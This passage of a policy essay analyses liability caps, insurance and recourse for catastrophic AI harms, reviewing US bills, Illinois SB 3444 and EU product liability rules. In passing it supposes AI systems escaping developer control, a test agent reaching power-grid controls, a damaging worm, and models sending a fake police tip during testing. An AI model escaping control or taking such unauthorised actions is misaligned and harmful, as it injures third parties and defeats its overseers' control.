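| Event | $1 billion of losses | 100 deaths in a year | Model escapes its developer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent under test reaches a power grid's controls, and engineers stop it before it does damage | No | No | Yes |
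| A medical chatbot's bad advice causes 50 extra deaths a year for ten years | Depends how the law values the deaths | No | No |
| A flaw in a payment agent costs three million people $400 each | Yes, if the law adds the losses together | No | No |

The type of failure is the only criterion that covers near misses, but on its own it would also cover trivial events. Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. An official applying Trout's definition would have to decide whether that event "easily could have caused" a catastrophe, which depends on what else the models could have reached.

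Two triggers would be simpler. A near miss leaves little damage to compensate, so a cap makes almost no difference. Any escape could trigger a duty to report and an inspection by the insurer, and defining "escape" broadly would then do little harm. The capped compensation rules could apply only if there was both a listed type of failure and an early official estimate that losses would be very large.

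The chatbot's 500 victims would not qualify, and probably should not. Their claims would arrive gradually, so an insurer could adjust its premiums and no single accident would exhaust the fund. Their main difficulty would be discovering that the chatbot was responsible, which a special rule for catastrophes would not help them do.

The payment flaw's $1.2 billion cost is made up of small losses, so it qualifies only if the law adds them together. The ARCH Act adds up deaths and injuries over twelve months across all of a developer's models, even if the accidents have unrelated causes. A company with hundreds of millions of users could reach the bill's threshold of 500 injuries through ordinary mistakes. This matters more with a cap, because a developer could combine separate failures from the same year and pay a single capped sum. A capped regime should therefore add losses together only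 when they come from the same flaw.

### Disputes at the boundary

A threshold of $1 billion, with a $100 billion cap above it, would give the parties reasons to argue about which side of the threshold an accident fell on. After a $1.1 billion accident, victims would want the special regime because they would not have to prove carelessness, while a developer that had been careful would want ordinary negligence law. After a $300 billion accident caused by a careless developer worth $1 trillion, the developer would want the special regime for its cap, and the victims would want ordinary negligence law so that they could sue for the full damages.

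A deployer would always prefer the special regime, since exclusivity would free it from liability. If a bank's careless use of an AI system caused $900 million of damage, the bank could owe the whole sum, but at $1.1 billion the special regime would apply and the bank would owe nothing. The bank would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the harm it had done.

The insurers might also disagree about which of them should pay if one company covered the developer's ordinary liability and a pool covered catastrophes. The statute could prevent delay by making the pool pay first and recover the money later if the accident turned out not to qualify. It should also specify what happens to people who settled under ordinary law before the losses passed the threshold.

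The ARCH Act creates fewer of these disputes because it adds a strict liability claim without removing any existing claims. The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* (2026) would create a much worse boundary. It would protect a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if it had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A merely careless developer could then owe damages for a moderate accident but nothing for a catastrophe.

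### Proving which model caused the harm

Even with channelled liability, victims must know whose model was involved before they know whom to sue. Escaped radiation can usually be traced to one reactor, but a cyberattack may leave no sign of which model wrote the code, and a criminal may have used several. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that harms are hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies do not publish full information about how they manage risk.

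Strict liability spares victims from finding the bad design choice, but not from identifying the model. The two shared-liability bills offer some help with proof:

- The Frontier AI Product Liability Act requires developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of model behaviour for six years. If records are missing, a court may assume that they would have counted against the developer.
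- The AI LEAD Act lets a court infer a defect without identifying it, if the accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and other causes do not fully explain it.

The record-keeping requirement is worth copying in a capped regime. It would work well for hosted models, because their developers can log each request, but badly for downloaded or stolen copies, because those run on other people's computers.

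*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) proposes a more detailed method, which would score how much each component of a system contributed to a harm and link each component to the party responsible for it. For the PocketOS accident, that might mean separate scores for the model, the agent software, the file access and the cloud system. But people would have to choose how much weight to give each kind of responsibility, and opposing lawyers would choose differently. Channelling would let victims collect compensation before anyone agreed on the scores, which would matter only when the companies divided the cost among themselves.

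Exclusive liability would fail if the evidence showed that one of three developers' models had caused the harm but not which one, because no victim could prove a claim against any developer. An industry pool could pay victims in that case.

### Developers beyond the court's reach

A developer with no assets in the victim's country may ignore a judgment there. The AI LEAD Act would bar foreign developers from offering a product in the United States unless they first appointed an agent there to receive legal papers. This would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but the agent would not have to hold any money to pay victims. The ban would also do little about model weights that anyone can download from abroad.

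The bill's fallback is more useful. If an American bank chose a foreign model and victims could not reach the model's developer, they could claim from the bank instead. Businesses would then have a reason to prefer developers that were solvent and answerable to American courts. A capped regime could use the same rule, but the deployer's liability should not exceed the developer's cap. The regime could excuse the deployer altogether if the foreign developer had bought the required insurance from an insurer with assets in the country.

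The fallback does not help when there is no deployer, as with the worm, or when the only deployer is an anonymous criminal. Victims would then need compensation from an industry pool or public money.

### Exclusive liability, with recourse

The best argument for making the developer exclusively liable to victims is still that insurers would not have to cover the same flaw many times over. If 10,000 deployers each bought $100 million of cover against a flaw in the same model, their insurers could owe up to $1 trillion for one accident. That is nearly all the spare capital Trout counted in American property and casualty insurance. Victims would also not have to wait while companies blamed one another, as the Dali's owner and builder are still doing.

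Even if victims could claim only from the developer, the developer or its insurer could have a right of recourse against whoever was at fault, once the victims had been compensated. The nuclear treaties define this right so narrowly that the careless bank would normally pay nothing.

A limited right of recourse would restore much of the bank's incentive. If the developer could recover a tenth of the $2 billion loss, the $1 million system of limits would save the bank $2 million on average, so the bank would buy it. If the developer could recover at most $50 million, the system would save the bank only $500,000, and the bank would still not buy it. The bank would need some insurance against recourse, but this would not recreate the problem of 10,000 policies paying at once, because recourse would cover only a deployer's own carelessness, and one bank's bad settings do not affect the other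 9,999 deployers.

The developer and the bank would have to argue about fault, but only after the victims had been paid. To shorten the argument, the statute could let the insurance pool publish required settings, such as spending limits and human approval for large transfers. A deployer that followed them would owe nothing. This would avoid penalising a business for inspecting a model carefully, as the French courts may have done when they held Total liable for the Erika oil spill.

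Deliberate wrongdoers should have no such limit, and victims should also be able to sue them directly. Insurers do not normally cover deliberate crimes, so these lawsuits would not require a second insurance policy. The same should apply to a company that knowingly removed a model's safeguards to sell it to criminals.

Cloud hosts and chip-makers are more like the reactor suppliers that India's recourse rule deterred. A law could protect them from recourse unless they acted deliberately or, in a host's case, allowed the model's weights to be stolen through gross negligence. The exception for theft would give hosts a reason to guard the weights, the one precaution the developer cannot take for them.

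## Whether a legislature would enact an AI cap and keep it

The nuclear and airline industries obtained liability caps while they were young. AI developers would be seeking one after becoming some of the most valuable companies in the world, so a legislature would have good reason to ask what the public would get in return.

### Bargaining in 1957 and now

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957, three months before the first full-scale American nuclear power station began operating at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. According to the Supreme Court in *Duke Power*, industry spokesmen had told Congress that their companies would have to withdraw from nuclear power unless it limited their liability. The companies had an obvious interest in saying so, and nobody tested the threat. But Congress depended on them, because in 1956 the House had rejected a plan for the government to build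 reactors itself. Foreign reactor makers had similar leverage over India until it gave up its recourse rule in 2025.

AI developers cannot credibly make the same threat, since Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 without a liability cap. Developers could still argue that new, uncapped liability would help China overtake them. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, most Republican members stressed competition with China, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). This argument counts against making the law stricter, but it gives Congress no reason to cap liability under existing law.

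Whether a developer would want the bargain depends on what it expects to owe without it. A developer rich enough to pay for the $300 billion worm might think victims would have a 20% chance of proving negligence, which makes its expected liability $60 billion. Strict liability with a $100 billion cap would cost it $100 billion, so it would probably refuse. It would accept if it put the victims' chances above one in three, or if Congress were about to impose uncapped strict liability, under which it would owe the full $300 billion.

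The victims' interests are the reverse, so with a rich developer there is little room for a deal that helps both sides. Both sides could save legal costs, and the developer might pay something extra to avoid a one-in-five chance of losing $300 billion. There is more room for a deal if the developer could pay only $50 billion. A 20% chance of collecting that is worth $10 billion to the victims, while a fully funded cap of $100 billion is worth ten times as much. But most of the extra money would have to come from insurers, rival developers or the state, each of which would have to agree to provide it.

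### The Illinois shield

In 2026 OpenAI backed a bill in Illinois that would have given developers much more than a cap. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444 in February. Its text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), defined a "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model had to have caused the harm or materially enabled it, in one of two ways:

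- someone created or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- the model acted without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would have been a crime if a person had done it

The developer would have owed nothing for such a harm unless it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, it had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It could redact trade secrets from both documents. The protocol had to describe the developer's tests, danger thresholds and safeguards, but the bill did not require any particular level of safety. A developer could skip these steps for a model it did not expect to differ materially from one it had already evaluated.

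The bill offered a safe harbour but set no ceiling on damages, required no insurance and created no fund. The table shows what a developer that met the bill's conditions would owe if its released model, acting by itself, caused $300 billion of property damage. It assumes the developer can pay and excludes punitive damages.

| Developer's conduct | Negligence law | SB 3444 | Strict liability, $100 billion cap | Strict liability, no cap |
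|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Nothing | Nothing | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Careless | $300 billion | Nothing | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Reckless | $300 billion | $300 billion | $100 billion, or $300 billion if the cap is breakable | $300 billion |

The worm would have been a harder case because its developer had not released the model. The developer could not have published a report at release, so a court would have had to decide whether the shield applied.

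OpenAI said the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer also warned against a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and asked for a federal framework, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). Those are reasons for uniform rules on testing and disclosure, but not for exempting careless developers from liability to their victims.

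The bill never left committee. The Illinois Senate extended the deadline three times, then sent the bill back to the Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly.

In the same session, Illinois passed a different law requiring large frontier developers to publish safety information and undergo yearly outside audits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the law gives victims no new right to sue. One failed state bill is limited evidence of what other legislatures would do, but the two bills together weaken the developers' bargaining position. SB 3444 would have granted the shield in return for transparency, and Illinois then required both transparency and audits without granting it. A developer that wants protection there will now have to offer something else, such as guaranteed money for victims.

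The RISE Act of 2025, an earlier federal bill whose text appears on Congress.wiki, also offered immunity instead of a cap. It would have protected developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals used their products to serve clients. Developers would have had to publish information about the product's limitations, and reckless ones would have lost the immunity. This kind of immunity costs a developer less than a high cap with compulsory insurance, so developers have little reason to propose the cap while they think they might get the immunity.

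### The federal government in 2026

The Trump administration has said it prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best way to guarantee safety is to make "the creators" liable for what they build, as Stanciuc reported. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, thinks existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to Eastland.

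This position is hard to reconcile with a cap, which would weaken the deterrent for the richest developers. Nor does the position imply support for strict liability, since existing law mostly requires victims to prove fault. A federal policy framework described by The Fulcrum is friendlier to developers. It would not hold them responsible when other people misuse their tools, and it calls for Congress to avoid open-ended liability. Congress could do that with either a cap or a safe harbour.

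Some proposals in Congress would keep fault as the test for liability. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill that would make developers liable for recklessly designing agents and users liable for recklessly deploying them. At a September hearing, the law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability instead.

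Two drafts in the House move towards that. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. It would make developers pay for harm done by their agents even if the developers had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Nearly all the worm's victims are third parties.

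The draft SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "an ambitious liability regime" but mentions neither a cap nor an insurance requirement. The liability clause is a small part of a bill that would also put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials block dangerous models. The sponsors' November announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), promoted the outline's civil penalties and emergency powers and did not mention lawsuits. The sponsors might therefore give up the liability clause, or accept a cap on liability, to save the rest of the bill.

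Neither draft is close to becoming law. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027. That should help both bills, but each will still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

If one of these bills came close to passing, developers would have their first strong reason to ask for a cap, and the sponsors might grant one to win votes. That is the most plausible route to an American cap. Even supporters of tougher liability value predictability. The findings of the AI LEAD Act, in the text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, state that "unpredictable allocations of liability" endanger public safety and the finances of whole industries.

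A federal cap would also have to override state law. If Congress capped only the new federal claim, victims could collect up to the cap and then sue under state law for the rest. The Oil Pollution Act lets states impose further liability in this way. None of the three main bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Supporters of a cap would therefore have to win an argument over state powers that they are currently losing in the House, although the Senate negotiators' draft shows that the argument is not over.

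### Europe removes an old ceiling

The European Union's 1985 Product Liability Directive once let each member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap had to be at least 70 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro, and Germany set its own at €85 million. Such a cap would have suited AI quite well, because copies of an AI model are identical items and one cap could have covered every injury caused by the same flaw.

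The directive that replaces it, adopted in 2024, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI. It drops the option of a national ceiling and forbids member states from limiting liability under it in other ways. A European government that wanted to cap what an AI developer owed to injured people under this directive would first have to persuade the EU to amend it.

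The new directive still leaves large gaps. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so the hospitals and factories that the worm shut down would need another legal basis to recover their losses. A developer can also escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market, which the worm's developer could do. Unless a member state has chosen otherwise, a developer is also not liable for a defect that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers of very capable models will probably rely on that defence often.

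The proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some of the remaining claims by letting courts order developers to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had caused the harm. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims outside the product directive therefore depend on national law, under which a government could still cap liability. Developers now face uncapped liability to some victims and uncertain liability to others, with no duty to insure against either.

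### Keeping the sum high enough

The Price-Anderson cap has lasted almost seventy years, but no accident has ever caused losses above it. The caps for airlines and tankers are better guides to whether a legislature would keep an AI cap, because victims' losses repeatedly exceeded them.

Fixed sums did much to undermine the airline limit. Indexing to consumer prices, the usual remedy, would not be enough for AI. Suppose the worst accident a model could cause doubles in size every two years, as companies connect models to more of the economy. After six years, it would have grown from $300 billion to $2.4 trillion. A $100 billion cap that rose by 3% a year would have reached $119 billion, and would cover 5% of the loss instead of a third.

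The cap would be less likely to become outdated if it rose with the developer's net assets, and a scheduled review could correct for changes the formula missed. The review should be automatic, as under the Montreal Convention, but happen every two years instead of every five because AI changes so fast. Insurers could accept this if each new cap applied only to later accidents, since they usually renew liability policies every year.

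An expiry date would put more pressure on the legislature. Even if models released before that date kept their cap, as existing reactors do under Price-Anderson, developers would soon be selling mostly uncapped models, because they replace their best ones within months. This would give them a strong incentive to agree to a higher cap before the deadline. Downloadable models are an exception because people may keep using old copies for years, so their cap should end on a fixed date.

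### Surviving the first catastrophe

No review can guarantee that damage from the first catastrophe will fall below the cap. After the Prestige oil spill, governments added another layer of compensation, but it came too late for that spill's victims. An AI law could include a second payer from the start, so that the first victims would benefit.

With a $100 billion cap, $200 billion of the worm's damage would remain uncovered. If businesses were spending $400 billion a year on frontier models, a 5% levy on that spending would raise $200 billion in ten years. The government could pay victims immediately and recover the money from the levy, much as Japan did with TEPCO and the other power companies. This would be politically difficult, because thousands of businesses would be paying for a developer's mistake. But those businesses would have benefited from the technology, unlike many of the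 victims and some taxpayers.

A second payer would also reduce the pressure to make rich companies outside the cap pay. A law could bar most claims against cloud companies and investors, but French claimants overcame a similar rule after the Erika oil spill. People who have already been compensated for most of their losses have less reason to spend years trying to get around such a rule, and judges have less reason to help them.

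Congress's promise of further help also made it easier for the Supreme Court to uphold the Price-Anderson cap. State courts can be much less willing to uphold caps. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down limits on damages for pain and suffering in 1997, and again in 2010 in *Lebron v. Gottlieb Memorial Hospital*, because it thought the legislature had taken over a power that belonged to judges. A cap enacted by Illinois would therefore be at risk in its own courts, and a victim in another state might be able to avoid it by suing at home. A federal cap with a funded second layer would be much harder to strike down or avoid.

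### Recklessness

Most legislatures would want reckless developers to lose the cap, because voters would find it hard to accept a law that protected a company after it had knowingly endangered them. SB 3444 and the RISE Act both made an exception for recklessness, but recklessness is difficult to define.

Under the modern shipping test, a developer that knowingly took a 1% chance of a $300 billion disaster would keep its cap, because the disaster was improbable. That test would protect nearly every developer whose model caused a catastrophe. Under a looser test, such as whether the developer consciously ignored a serious risk, victims could nearly always argue that the developer knew of the risk, because developers often find dangerous behaviour when testing their own models. The cap would then depend on a long trial about fault, as the airline limit did after Lockerbie.

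The Oil Pollution Act suggests a better method, since breaking a federal safety rule is enough to lose the Act's liability cap. An AI law could list the conduct that forfeits the cap, such as releasing a model that had failed a required test, switching off required monitoring, or hiding from the insurer that a model had escaped before. Courts would still have to decide whether the developer had done any of these things, but that is a narrower question than whether it had been reckless. The list would need updating as regulators learned which safeguards mattered, and this could be done when the cap is reviewed.

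The insurer should keep its own limit even when the developer loses the cap, as oil tanker insurers do. The law could also require the insurer and the pool to pay the capped sum first. Victims of the worm would then receive the $100 billion while the courts decided whether the developer's shareholders owed the rest.
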